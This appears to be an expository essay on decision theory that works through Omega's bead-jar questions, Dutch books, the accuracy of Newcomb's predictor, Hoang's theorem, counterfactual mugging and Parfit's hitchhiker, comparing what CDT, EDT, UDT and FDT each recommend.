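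The same calculation is harder when Omega asks the question, because the agent may not be able to list the questions Omega could have asked. A commenter on the bead jar supposed that Omega went on to ask whether the bead might be striped or made of wood. An agent that had considered only plain colours gave stripes a probability of zero, and updating can't raise a probability from zero, so the agent would have to go back and change its prior. Another commenter noted that it should do this only if Omega hasn't already said that the beads are solid colours. Shafer credits the mathematician Felix Hausdorff with distinguishing, in 1901, between learning which of several known possibilities is true and learning that there are more possibilities than one had realised.

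Shafer concludes that models with updating rules are only one limited set of tools, and that people need other methods for unanticipated evidence. In the puzzles considered here, the analyst can usually avoid this difficulty by listing a few plausible askers and assigning each a probability, as in the 7/36 calculation. The accuracy of the answer then depends on the list, but anyone who objects can name the missing asker.

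### Twelve questions and a sure loss

Alicorn's main argument against answering 1/2 was that it lets Omega take the agent's money. Omega asks about red, and the agent says 1/2. Omega offers to pay $3 if the bead is red in return for $1 if it isn't, and the agent accepts because the bet is good for it at any probability above 1/4. Omega then does the same for each of the other eleven colours. Whichever colour the bead is, the agent wins $3 on one bet and loses $1 on each of the other eleven, for a net loss of $8. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and many take vulnerability to one as a sign of irrationality.

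Defenders of 1/2 replied that they wouldn't keep giving the same answer. When Omega asks about blue, the agent learns that blue is a possibility worth mentioning and lowers its probability for red. One commenter promised that their probabilities for different colours would never add up to more than 1 at any one time.

That promise isn't enough to prevent a loss. Suppose the agent says 1/2 for red, then 1/3 each for red and blue, then 1/4 each for red, blue and green. Its probabilities never add up to more than 1. But if it buys a ticket paying $1 on each colour as Omega mentions it, at the price it then thinks fair, it spends 50, 33 and 25 cents, a total of $1.08, on tickets that can return at most $1.

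The commenter accepted that the bets together might lose money but denied that this showed an error of judgement, because the agent hadn't expected the later questions when it made the first bet. Alicorn answered that if only another question comes between two bets, a guaranteed loss shows a considerable failure of rationality. The commenter replied that Alicorn had already used the first question to move from 1/2 towards 1/12, so later questions must count too. But Alicorn could have reached 1/12 from Omega's statement that the beads are coloured, without treating the choice of question as evidence, which weakens this reply.

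The better test is whether the agent had allowed for further questions. Suppose that, in the example of the two-colour jar, each of the three equally likely askers keeps asking about new colours until it has none left. After the first question, the agent pays its fair price of $7 for a ticket that returns $36 if the bead is red. A second question, about blue, leaves the probability of red at 7/36. A third question rules out the asker who mentions only colours in the jar, because that asker had only two to mention. The probability of red falls to 1/24, and the ticket is now worth $1.50. If Omega buys it back at that price, it makes a sure profit of $5.50 from the agent.

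But if the questions had stopped after two, the agent would have known that both colours were in the jar, and the ticket would have been worth $18. The agent gave this a probability of 1/3, so its 1/3 chance of gaining $11 exactly balanced its 2/3 chance of losing $5.50. It therefore made no mistake, even though its answers changed and it lost money.

The agent would have made a mistake if it had known from the start that Omega would ask about all twelve colours. It would then have learned nothing from the later questions, so it should have said 1/12 at once. As one commenter said, the agent's first estimate should account for the further questions it expects. Alicorn's argument is therefore decisive against an agent that foresees all twelve questions and still says 1/2, but if the agent has a reasonable prior over when Omega will stop, the argument shows only that some sequences of questions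 are unlucky.

### Questions that come with an offer

In the conversation Alicorn described, Omega offers a bet as well as asking a question. One commenter said he would refuse the bet because Omega knows more than he does and its willingness to bet is evidence. Another said that an offer of three to one on red would make him cut his estimate from 50% to perhaps 12.5%, while the same odds against red would make him think the bead was probably red. He would adjust less, and might accept, if the offer came from a bystander who knew nothing about the jar.

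Alicorn objected that Omega doesn't need money and might well offer a bet that favours the agent. The first commenter replied that Omega might still want to show that the agent was open to a Dutch book. What the agent can learn from the offer depends on what Omega knows and wants, and the agent can include both in its calculation.

In the two-colour jar example, where the probability of red is 1/12, suppose Omega offers to pay the agent $15 if the bead is red, and the agent pays $1 if it isn't. The bet favours the agent whenever the probability of red is above 1/16, so the agent should accept if the offer isn't evidence about what the jar contains. But suppose Omega knows which colours are in the jar and makes the offer only when it expects to profit. If the jar contains red beads, the bet would cost Omega $7 on average, so it makes no offer. An offer therefore means that the jar contains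 no red beads, and the agent would lose $1 by accepting.

If Omega makes the offer whatever the jar contains, the probability of red stays at 1/12. If *s* is the agent's prior probability that Omega is seeking a profit, and the only alternative is that Omega makes the offer regardless, the probability of red after the offer is (1 − *s*)/(12 − 2*s*). This falls below 1/16 once *s* exceeds 2/7. An agent that thinks there is at least a 30% chance that Omega is seeking a profit should therefore decline a bet that looked good before Omega proposed it.

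Monty Hall's offer to switch can be misleading in the same way. Pynes, in *If Monty Hall Falls or Crawls*, explicitly assumes that the host doesn't reserve the offer for contestants who have already picked the car. Suppose the agent gives probability *c* to a hostile host, who does reserve it for them, and 1 − *c* to the standard host, who always makes it. The hostile host makes the offer in only one game out of three, so receiving it is some evidence that the host is the standard one. Given the offer, switching wins with probability 2(1 − *c*)/(3 − 2*c*). This is above one half when *c* is below one half, so the agent should switch if it initially thought the host was more likely to be standard than hostile.

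Omega can also ask for a probability in a way that rewards honesty without hinting at the answer. One commenter suggested a proper scoring rule, a payment scheme under which the agent does best on average by reporting what it believes. For example, Omega could pay $1 minus the square of the gap between the agent's number and the result, counting red as 1 and any other colour as 0. An agent whose probability for red is 1/12 then does best by saying 1/12. If Omega would have offered this scheme whatever the jar contained, the offer isn't evidence about the beads, though Omega's choice to ask about red may be.

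### Signs that an analysis has ignored the protocol

The clearest sign that an agent has updated incorrectly is that its probability would move in the same direction whatever it heard. Grünwald and Halpern discuss a puzzle in which two of three prisoners, *a*, *b* and *c*, will be executed. Prisoner *a* asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. If the jailer names *b*, and *a* only rules out *b*'s survival, *a*'s chance of execution falls from 2/3 to 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 if the jailer names *c*. But if both answers justified 1/2, *a* could have adopted that figure without asking. If the jailer chooses at random when *b* and *c* will both die, *a*'s chance stays at 2/3. If he instead avoids naming *c* whenever he can, hearing "*c*" means that *b* will live and *a* will certainly die.

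Another sign is an argument that gives the same result for every asker or host. Rosenthal calls one popular explanation of Monty Hall the "Shaky Solution". It holds that the agent's first pick had a 1/3 chance of being right and that the host was always going to open another door, so the chance must still be 1/3. That is correct for the standard host, but the same argument also gives 1/3 for the host who slips, where the right answer is 1/2.

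An analysis may also have used the evidence only to rule out hypotheses. Fallis and Lewis find this method in a popular educational video, which removes every hypothesis the evidence contradicts and rescales the probabilities of the rest without considering how likely the evidence was under each one. In the bead jar with three equally likely askers, the question about red rules out none of the jar's possible contents, since at least one asker could have mentioned red whatever the jar held. The method would therefore leave the probability of red at 1/12, but the correct figure is 7/36.

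## How well the predictor knows the agent, and what it wants

An EDT agent choosing between one box and two needs two probabilities: the chance that box B is full if it takes only B, and the chance that B is full if it takes both. Descriptions of Newcomb's problem usually give other information, such as a record of correct forecasts or a single percentage. The philosopher Isaac Levi complained in *Newcomb's many problems* (1978, first published in 1975) that a statement of the predictor's reliability does not determine these two probabilities.

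### What "90% accurate" leaves open

"90% accurate" might mean that the predictor foresaw the choices of 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers (accuracy given the act), or that 90% of its one-box forecasts and 90% of its two-box forecasts turn out to be right (accuracy given the forecast). The agent needs accuracy given the act, because it is choosing an act and can't see the forecast. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) expresses accuracy the first way, as the probability that the predictor forecast one box given that the agent takes one box.

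The two accuracies can be far apart. The table shows 100,000 people who have played against a predictor that hardly ever forecasts one-boxing.

| | Took B alone | Took both | Share of forecasts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast: one box | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Forecast: two boxes | 9,999 | 89,991 | 90% |
| Share of people whose choice the predictor foresaw | 0.09% | 99.999% | |

This predictor is right 90% of the time whichever forecast it makes, but only 9 of the 10,008 one-boxers found the million. One-boxers won about $899 on average and two-boxers about $1,011, so EDT recommends taking both boxes, even though 90% is far above the 50.05% threshold. To calculate the predictor's accuracy for each choice from its accuracy for each forecast, the agent has to know how often the predictor makes each forecast. If it made each forecast half the time, it would also be right about 90% of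 one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers.

An overall success rate is even less informative to the agent. Readers of *Scientific American* who wrote in about the problem favoured one box by five to two, and Slate points out that a predictor could be right about more than 70% of them by always forecasting one-boxing. Among the philosophers who picked a side in the 2020 survey, a predictor that always forecast two-boxing would have been right about 56% of the time. Neither predictor uses any information about the individual agent. Box B is always full with the first and always empty with the second, so taking both boxes is worth an extra $1,000 with either.

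Nozick stipulated that the agent is nearly certain that the forecast is right, but this is also an overall probability. If a predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone, an agent that is 99% sure it will one-box can be 99% sure that the predictor will be right about it.

### Group statistics and individual detail

Slate suggests that a psychologist could do better than a constant forecast by tracking how women, left-handers, Republicans or people with doctorates tend to choose. Suppose 90% of left-handers take B alone, 90% of right-handers take both boxes, and equal numbers of each play. A predictor that uses only handedness is then 90% accurate given the act and 90% accurate given the forecast.

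Even so, a left-hander who knows this method knows that B is full, and a right-hander who knows it knows that B is empty. Each does better by taking both boxes. EDT agrees with CDT here, because the choice tells the agent nothing new about the contents. FDT agrees too, because nobody's handedness depends on the output of their decision procedure. The Slate article also favors taking both boxes against a predictor that relies on such statistics, but leans toward taking only B from a genuine clairvoyant.

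The 90% figure is correct when nothing is known about the player. An agent needs the predictor's accuracy among people who share everything the agent knows about itself, and this predictor makes the same forecast for every left-hander. If an agent doesn't know which traits the predictor uses, its choice may be a sign that it has traits associated with one-boxing, and EDT may then recommend one-boxing. But if the agent can notice its own inclination before it acts, the defence of EDT in the smoking lesion case applies here too and favours taking both boxes.

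Leslie (1991) describes a record of correct predictions that a predictor relying on group statistics couldn't achieve. The agent has faced the same two boxes twenty thousand times, often choosing at the last moment and as randomly as it could. Each time it opened the opaque box, it found a message from a "Professor Laplace", who had correctly predicted the choice. The agent's sex, handedness and education presumably never changed, so a forecast based on them wouldn't have changed either and would often have been wrong. If the agent took each option many times, the record also shows how accurate the predictor was given each act, which answers Levi's complaint.

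In Nozick's version of the problem, the predictor has never, as far as the agent knows, been wrong about the agent's choices. It has also often been right about other people in the same situation, many of them similar to the agent. Its successes with other people are weaker evidence, because it might have relied on group statistics or rigged the sample. In one online discussion, a sceptic suggested that an alien predictor could have spent decades planting artificial people who would choose as it had planned. Its perfect record with them would be no evidence that it could predict anyone else.

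### One problem or two games

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. Newcomb told Benford, a physicist who had worked with him, that he would just take box B because there was no point in fighting a godlike being.

Let *y* be the agent's choice and *g* the predictor's forecast. There are two ways to break down the joint probability of *y* and *g*:

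P(*y*, *g*) = P(*g* | *y*) × P(*y*)

P(*y*, *g*) = P(*y* | *g*) × P(*g*)

Wolpert and Benford call the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist. Fearful uses the first equation, in which the predictor sets P(*g* | *y*), its accuracy given the act, and the agent sets P(*y*). If the predictor is perfect, the agent's best strategy is to take only B with certainty and collect $1,000,000. Realist uses the second equation, in which the predictor sets P(*g*) and the agent sets P(*y* | *g*). The agent can't see which forecast the predictor made, so P(*y* | *g*) must be the same for both forecasts. Taking both boxes is then best whatever P(*g*) is.

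The two games can't both be going on. Suppose the predictor is right with probability *α* whichever act the agent performs, and let *z* be the probability that the agent takes both boxes. After a two-box forecast, the odds that the agent takes both are *αz* to (1 − *α*)(1 − *z*). After a one-box forecast, they are (1 − *α*)*z* to *α*(1 − *z*). Realist requires these odds to be equal. If *α* is above one half, they are equal only when *z* is 0 or 1, so if the agent might perform either act, its choice can't be independent of the forecast.

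Wolpert and Benford call the assumption of perfect prediction a red herring because the two games conflict at any accuracy above one half. They are right about the conflict, but accuracy still determines what Fearful should do. If *α* is between 0.5 and 0.5005, the games are still incompatible, but taking both boxes is the better choice in each.

They also consider an agent that can pick which game to play. Against a perfect predictor, Fearful's game is worth $1,000,000. Realist's game is worth $1,000 plus $1,000,000 times the probability of a one-box forecast, so the agent should pick it only if that probability is above 0.999.

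Nothing in Wolpert and Benford's mathematics refers to time, so the prediction could come after the choice. In that version, the predictor might watch what the agent does and then fill the box. Fearful assumes the predictor can see the choice, while Realist assumes the agent can hide it. They conclude that Newcomb's question is badly posed until someone specifies the game, and that it then has a single correct answer. A forum post, *Newcomb's Problem as an Epistemic Rorschach Test*, similarly describes the two camps as talking past each other.

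This diagnosis doesn't fit most philosophical defenders of two-boxing, who don't claim that the choice is statistically independent of the forecast. They can accept that an earlier brain state produced both, making them strongly correlated, and still point out that taking the second box has no effect on the first. Wolpert and Benford's diagrams contain only the choice and the forecast, so they can't represent a common cause. Wolpert and Benford consider it a merit of their solution that it doesn't need the concept of causality, but a causal theorist would say that they have left out the fact that matters. Their analysis does establish that an agent can't assume both that the forecast is informative and that the choice is statistically independent of it.

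### When the predictor has more data than the agent

Neither kind of accuracy accounts for what the agent already knows about itself. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, measures the predictor's knowledge against the agent's. He divides the agent into an epistemic system, which forms beliefs, and a decision system, which chooses. The epistemic system is never certain what the decision system will do.

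Let *r* be the sure prize in box A and *R* the possible prize in box B. Let *p* be the agent's probability that it will one-box, which lies strictly between 0 and 1. The predictor uses its data to calculate *ω*, its own probability that the agent will one-box. It then tosses a biased coin and fills B with probability *ω*, so if it thinks one-boxing 80% likely, it fills B 80% of the time. The agent doesn't know *ω*, and *σ*² is the variance of *ω* according to the agent's beliefs. Hoang assumes the agent believes that the predictor updates by Bayes' rule, started from the same prior as the agent, and has all of the agent's data and possibly more.

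The proof first shows that if the agent learned *ω*, the predictor's probability that the agent will one-box, it should adopt *ω* as its own probability. This is because the predictor has reasoned correctly from the same starting point with at least as much evidence. The agent's present probability of one-boxing, *p*, must therefore equal the average of the values *ω* might take, so E(*ω*) = *p*. Since the predictor fills B with probability *ω*, the agent's probability that B is full is also *p*.

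Next, the agent supposes that it one-boxes. For any given *ω*, the coin and the choice are independent, and the probability that the agent one-boxes and B is full is *ω* × *ω*. Averaged over the possible values of *ω*, this is E(*ω*²), which equals *p*² + *σ*². Dividing by *p*, the probability of one-boxing, gives

P(B full | one box) = *p* + *σ*²/*p*.

The total probability that B is full is *p*, so the probability that B is full and the agent takes both boxes is *p* − *p*² − *σ*². Dividing this by 1 − *p* gives

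P(B full | two boxes) = *p* − *σ*²/(1 − *p*).

One-boxing therefore raises the probability of the large prize, compared with two-boxing, by *σ*²/*p* + *σ*²/(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *σ*²/(*p*(1 − *p*)). Multiplied by *R*, this must be at least *r* for one-boxing to have the higher conditional expectation, or an equal one. Hoang's theorem states that this happens exactly when

*r*/*R* ≤ *σ*²/(*p*(1 − *p*)).

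The quantity *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of the agent's choice, counting one-boxing as 1 and two-boxing as 0. The right-hand side is the share of this variance that the agent expects the predictor's data to remove. It is 0 if the predictor has no useful extra data and 1 if the predictor knows exactly what the agent will do. With the usual prizes, *r*/*R* is 0.001, so the predictor needs to remove only a thousandth of the agent's uncertainty about its own choice.

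For an agent with *p* = 0.5, a standard deviation of about 0.016 in *ω* is enough to favor one-boxing. For example, suppose the agent thinks the predictor's probability is equally likely to be 0.484 or 0.516. B is then full with probability 0.500512 if the agent one-boxes and 0.499488 if it two-boxes. The difference is worth $1,024, slightly more than the $1,000 in box A.

Hoang also proves that extra data never reduces *σ*², so giving the predictor more information never weakens the case for one-boxing. If the agent is sure that *ω* will be extremely close to 0 or 1, the right-hand side approaches 1, and one-boxing has the higher expectation for any fixed *R* larger than *r*.

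If the predictor has the same data as the agent, the agent's choice reveals nothing about the coin, because the agent can already work out that *ω* equals *p*, which makes *σ*² zero. If an agent is 99% sure it will one-box, for example, the predictor fills B with probability 0.99, and its coin matches the agent's choice 98.02% of the time. One-boxing then has an expected payoff of $990,000 and two-boxing $991,000. An EDT agent can therefore take both boxes even when the predictor's overall accuracy is 98%, because the agent could have predicted its own choices equally well.

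Someone else may know more about an agent's decision than the agent does. Hoang mentions Benjamin Libet's experiments on brain activity before conscious decisions, companies that hire outside auditors to find out how their own decisions are made, and a philosopher who has posed the problem to generations of students. The philosopher has an advantage over a student only if he or she has learned something from this experience that the student doesn't know, and the student may know the same facts about similar students.

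The theorem doesn't apply if the agent has evidence that the predictor lacks. If the agent has all of the predictor's data, it knows *ω*. Hoang shows that two-boxing then has the higher expectation, as long as the coin is independent of the choice given what the agent knows. In the most realistic case, each has some data that the other lacks. The agent then has no general reason to adopt the predictor's probability, and the first step of the proof fails. Hoang expects the same pattern to hold, with more data on the predictor's side favouring one-boxing, but he hasn't proved it.

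A predictor that knows the agent's beliefs can also make the agent expect to choose badly. Hoang imagines ten opaque boxes, of which the agent must take one. The predictor puts the prize in the first box that the agent gives itself at most a 10% chance of taking. The agent knows all this, so it knows where the prize is. But if it were more than 10% confident of taking that box, the predictor would have put the prize in a different one. The agent must therefore think it at least 90% likely that it will choose badly. Hoang infers that no decision procedure can guarantee choosing the act with the highest conditional expectation in every problem.

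### From expectation to choice

A causal theorist can accept every line of Hoang's proof and still take both boxes. The theorem compares expectations conditional on each act. The extra *σ*²/*p* appears because one-boxing is evidence that *ω* was high, though it doesn't cause *ω* to be high. A CDT agent assigns probability *p* to B being full whichever act it considers, so it values two-boxing at *r* more than one-boxing, and *σ*² doesn't affect the comparison. Hoang calls his conditional expectations "counterfactuals" and sets aside Pearl's "do" operator as an addition to pure Bayesian reasoning, but CDT requires that addition. The theorem therefore shows when an EDT agent should one-box, but it gives no reason to prefer EDT.

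Another difficulty concerns *p*. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi argues that an agent shouldn't assign probabilities to the options it is choosing between, as does the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. One reason to agree is that betting odds are a poor measure of belief when the agent can decide whether it wins the bet. If Levi is right, a deliberating agent has no *p*, and Hoang's inequality can't be evaluated.

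Hoang divides the agent into a system that forms beliefs and one that chooses. This is a partial answer, since *p* belongs only to the first. The division works well for a company with separate research and management departments, but less well for a person asking what to do. EDT doesn't need *p* if the agent takes the two conditional probabilities directly from evidence, such as Leslie's twenty thousand trials. This requires treating conditional probabilities as basic, whereas Maitzen and Wilson define them as ratios with the probability of the act as the denominator.

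### What the predictor wants

So far the predictor has rewarded one-boxing by stipulation. Nozick suggested a story about a being from another planet whom the agent knows to be friendly. A predictor the agent doesn't know might have other aims, such as rewarding independence of mind, giving money away or, if it charges for the boxes, making a profit. An agent unsure of the predictor's motives can assign a prior probability to each.

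Let *q* be the probability that the predictor rewards one-boxers, and *s* the probability that it rewards two-boxers by filling B when it forecasts that the agent will take both boxes. Both kinds of predictor forecast correctly with probability *a*, whichever act the agent chooses. Otherwise, the predictor fills B whatever it forecasts.

| What the predictor does | Prior | Chance that B is full if the agent takes B alone | Chance that B is full if the agent takes both |
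|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards one-boxers | *q* | *a* | 1 − *a* |
| Rewards two-boxers | *s* | 1 − *a* | *a* |
| Fills B regardless | 1 − *q* − *s* | 1 | 1 |

Weighting each row by its prior and subtracting the last column from the one before it leaves (*q* − *s*)(2*a* − 1). EDT therefore recommends one-boxing when

(*q* − *s*)(2*a* − 1)*R* > *r*.

With the usual prizes and *a* = 0.99, EDT recommends one-boxing only if *q* − *s* exceeds about 0.00102. Predictors that fill B regardless of their forecast don't affect this threshold, and neither would predictors that always left it empty. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the predictor ignores its own forecast. EDT still recommends one-boxing if the remaining 1% of probability splits 56 to 44 in favour of predictors that reward one-boxers. If the split is exactly even, EDT recommends taking both boxes, however accurate the predictors are.

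An even split is hard to justify once the predictor has explained its rule. An honest predictor that rewards one-boxers would give this explanation, but one that rewards two-boxers would have to lie to give it. Unless the agent thinks this lie is about as common as the truth, *q* should be well above *s*. When Omega asks for money instead of offering boxes, the corresponding rival is called Nomega.

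Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the same choice whatever the predictor's motives are, because the dominance argument applies in every case. A CDT agent's prior over those motives does change how much it expects to win.

The formula for EDT assumes that the predictor's motive is independent of the agent's choice, which can fail if predictors choose whom to approach. Suppose 80 of 100 players are one-boxers, and 64 of them meet a predictor that rewards one-boxers while 16 meet one that rewards two-boxers. Of the 20 two-boxers, 2 meet the first kind and 18 the second. Overall, *q* is 0.66 and *s* is 0.34, so the formula strongly favours one-boxing. But with *a* = 0.99, one-boxers find B full 79.4% of the time and two-boxers 89.2% of the time. EDT recommends taking both boxes, because in this population taking both is evidence of having met a predictor that rewards it.

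One respondent in an online discussion of the problem said that in real life they might well take neither box. If they didn't trust the motives of whoever set up the game, they expected to do better by refusing every option that person encouraged them to take, since the box might be poisoned, for example.

This kind of trap can change the right choice under CDT as well as EDT, because taking a box would cause the harm. Suppose the agent would give up $10 million to avoid the trap. An EDT agent that otherwise expects $990,000 from one-boxing should walk away if it thinks a trap is more than 9.9% likely. A CDT agent that thinks B is as likely to be full as empty expects $501,000 from taking both boxes, so it should walk away if it thinks a trap is more than 5.01% likely. The respondent admitted that refusing also has a downside, since anyone who walks away will never learn whether the boxes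 held anything valuable.

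## Working out each theory's answer when the predictor asks for money

Of the four theories, only CDT recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The theories split differently when the predictor asks for money, because by then the agent has often learned something that changes what it can gain.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov posed the best-known problem of this kind in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin and is asking for $100 because the coin came up tails. On heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. Omega can work out what the agent would do on tails even if it never asks.

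Nesov stipulates that Omega is completely honest, so the agent can believe the story. The other stipulations remove the ordinary reasons for paying. Omega will never return, so the agent can't pay now to earn a better forecast next time. The agent first hears of the deal after the coin has landed, so it has had no chance to commit itself. Nesov also makes the coin deterministic, so that it lands tails in nearly all worlds under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Otherwise an agent might pay to benefit a counterpart in a world where the coin landed heads.

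A CDT agent that has seen tails refuses, because E(*V* | do(pay), tails) is −$100 and E(*V* | do(refuse), tails) is $0. An EDT agent conditions on its act instead of intervening, but it has also conditioned on tails, so it gets the same two values and refuses too. Paying is evidence that Omega would have rewarded the agent on heads, but the agent already knows the coin landed tails.

A UDT agent ranks policies by the prior. Omega asks for money only on tails, so there are two policies to compare.

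| Policy | If heads | If tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The UDT agent pays. The FDT agent also pays, but its reasoning is slightly different. When it sees tails, it intervenes on the output its procedure gives for that observation, and it keeps the probability of each face at one half instead of conditioning on tails. That output determines both whether the agent pays on tails and what Omega predicts on heads. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes the same link between an agent and a twin that runs the same algorithm.

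UDT can recommend paying even when the predictor is imperfect. If Omega predicts correctly with probability *a* whichever policy the agent has, the expected value of paying is $5,000*a* − $50 and the expected value of refusing is $5,000(1 − *a*), so paying is better whenever *a* exceeds 0.505.

UDT's recommendation depends on the agent's prior. If the prior probability of tails is above about 99%, the best policy is to refuse. UDT doesn't specify how much the agent should already know when it forms its prior, and this matters if Omega uses a mathematical fact instead of a coin. An agent that has always known that pi begins with 3 has no reason to pay an Omega that would have rewarded it if pi began with 4. The answer is less obvious for the 10,000th digit, which the agent could calculate but hasn't.

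If Omega had asked the agent before the toss whether it accepted the deal, and had then enforced its answer, all four theories would have recommended accepting. The theories differ only in what they recommend once the agent knows it has lost.

### The case for paying

One commenter on Nesov's post asked readers to imagine Omega telling them that it would have given them $10,000, but predicted they would refuse to pay on tails. They would then wish they were the sort of person who pays. Before the toss, this scene is as likely as the one in which Omega asks for $100, so they should want to be that sort of person, which requires paying when the coin lands tails.

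Another argument for paying appeals to consistency over time. Nesov notes that an agent that knew about the deal in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused Omega. After tails, even a CDT or EDT agent would then pay, because losing $100 is better than losing $1,000. Both theories recommend signing the contract before the toss, but refusing to pay after tails if there is no contract. Yet the agent's desires are the same before and after the toss, and it always knew that the coin might land tails. Defenders of paying think that an agent with a good decision theory shouldn't need a contract to do what the theory recommended committing to earlier.

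Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, add that an agent that chooses policies can always imitate one that updates on what it sees, because "update, then pick the best act" is itself a policy. The reverse isn't true. Choosing the best policy therefore never has a lower expected value under the prior than updating, and in counterfactual mugging its expected value is $4,950 higher.

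The same structure can arise without Omega's offer, which some people dislike because it is so strange. In a card game from *Embedded Agency* (2019), Alice receives a high or a low card at random and may show it to Bob, who knows how she reasons. Bob then states his probability that the card is high, and Alice pays the square of that number in dollars. If she always hides her card, Bob says one half and she pays 25 cents. When she holds a low card, she can save the 25 cents by showing it. But if she shows every low card, Bob will know that any hidden card is high, and she will pay a dollar whenever she holds a high one, which raises her average loss from 25 cents to 50. Hiding a low card is like paying Omega, because it costs Alice 25 cents and would have benefited her only if she had been dealt the high card.

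Defenders of paying also use a symmetric version of Nesov's problem, sometimes called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Omega tosses the coin, announces the result and asks for $100 whichever way it landed. It then gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 |
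| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

An agent that always pays ends up with $9,900 however the coin lands, and one that never pays ends up with nothing. UDT recommends always paying. FDT does too, because paying on heads adds $4,950 to the expected value before the toss whatever the agent would do on tails, and paying on tails adds the same amount whatever it would do on heads. A CDT agent treats Omega's forecast as fixed, so it refuses and gets nothing. An EDT agent that has seen heads pays if doing so is strong enough evidence to raise the probability that it would have paid on tails by more than one percentage point.

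In the symmetric version, agents who pay end up richer in the actual world than agents who refuse. This is a serious problem for the view that an agent should never care what it would have done in other circumstances. This result is weaker evidence about Nesov's original problem, where an agent who pays after seeing tails loses $100 and never gets it back.

### The case for refusing

People who would refuse to pay don't dispute that, before the toss, payers can expect to gain $4,950 on average, so repeating this doesn't answer them. They accept that the agent would have missed a prize if the coin had landed heads, but they say this no longer matters because it landed tails. One commenter observed that the coin had already been tossed, so the agent no longer had an equal chance of winning $10,000 and losing $100.

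Refusers also deny that the agent should act as if it had signed a contract. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that acts as if it had committed to one-boxing usually finds the million. But an agent that sees tails and acts as if it had committed to paying loses $100 and gains nothing. If it refuses, it learns that it had made no commitment.

One-boxers often argue that rational agents should win, and they note that they end up richer. Refusers can use the same argument here, since an agent that keeps its $100 has more money than one that pays. Nesov ended by asking whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit counts as winning.

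Another defence of refusing appeals to the agent's values. Decision theories generally take an agent's desires as given, however odd. If an agent could enjoy being hit on the head with a hammer, it could also be indifferent to money it would have received in a situation that didn't occur. Suppose that, after seeing tails, an agent gives each dollar it would have won on heads a fraction *w* of the weight it gives an actual dollar. It pays if *w* × $10,000 is more than $100, that is, if *w* is above 0.01. A refuser can set *w* at zero without contradiction. Following UDT here is equivalent to setting *w* at one, although a UDT theorist would say that the agent values only ordinary money and is comparing policies from before the toss.

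Some commenters raised the stakes. One had Omega say that on heads it would have explained how to build a friendly artificial intelligence, and that on tails it wants the agent to murder fifteen people. Another replied that anyone who seemed to hear this offer would be more likely to have gone insane than to have met Omega. That is a good reason to refuse in practice, but it leaves open what someone who knew they were sane should do. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* criticizes a similar high-stakes example by the philosopher William MacAskill for only making the outcomes more extreme. Its author thinks that accepting a sure loss could be rational if it is part of a plan worth adopting, and sees a good case for giving up dominance.

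In a more everyday version, paying seems more reasonable. Two $100 tickets remain in a lottery with a $10,000 prize. The sellers call while you are out, and your neighbour Bob buys one of the tickets for you. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. The commenter who invented this story asked whether you should pay him, and another said yes, because the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But others pointed out that you have a continuing friendship with Bob and want to encourage such favours. It is also unclear whether Bob would have kept the winnings if he had expected you not to repay him. Those differences probably explain much of the feeling that you should pay.

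### What each side assumes

The argument from policies depends on the premise that the ranking made before the toss should still guide the agent after it. Refusers reject this premise. They can agree that paying was the best policy to adopt and still say that the agent now faces a different choice.

The argument from consistency assumes that a theory is at fault if it recommends one thing in advance and another later, when the agent's desires haven't changed. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal decision theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, accept this inconsistency as rational. In Nesov's problem, the agent also never made the earlier plan, because it hadn't heard of the deal. *Embedded Agency* concedes that UDT makes sense only if an earlier self could foresee every possible situation, which no real agent can do.

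The argument for refusing rests on the premise that only outcomes still possible, given everything the agent knows, should count. UDT theorists reject that premise, so pointing out that the prize is already lost won't persuade them. Expected utility theory doesn't settle the dispute, because both sides maximise expected utility but disagree about which probabilities to use.

An agent unsure whether to pay might hedge by assigning a probability *x* to the payers being right and comparing *x* × $4,950 with (1 − *x*) × $100. It would then pay whenever *x* was above about 2%. But this comparison assumes that dollars expected before the toss can be weighed against dollars lost after it, and someone who thinks the toss has made the expected dollars worthless has no reason to accept that.

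### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit, paying seems much more natural. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to the city if the agent promises to withdraw $1,000 on arrival and give it to her. The driver can't enforce the promise, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether the agent will keep it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, dying is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

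Suppose the agent has reached the city. A CDT agent compares losing $1,000 with losing nothing and keeps the money. An EDT agent does the same, because it is already safe and its choice is no longer evidence about whether the driver will rescue it. An agent that foresees this can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will almost certainly leave it behind.

UDT compares the policies from the agent's position in the desert. If the driver is equally accurate about payers and refusers, a payer gets the lift 99% of the time and dies 1% of the time. Its expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. A refuser gets the lift only when the driver makes a mistake, so its expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. UDT and FDT both recommend paying. In the desert, a CDT or EDT agent would spend up to $979,010 on a way to bind itself to pay.

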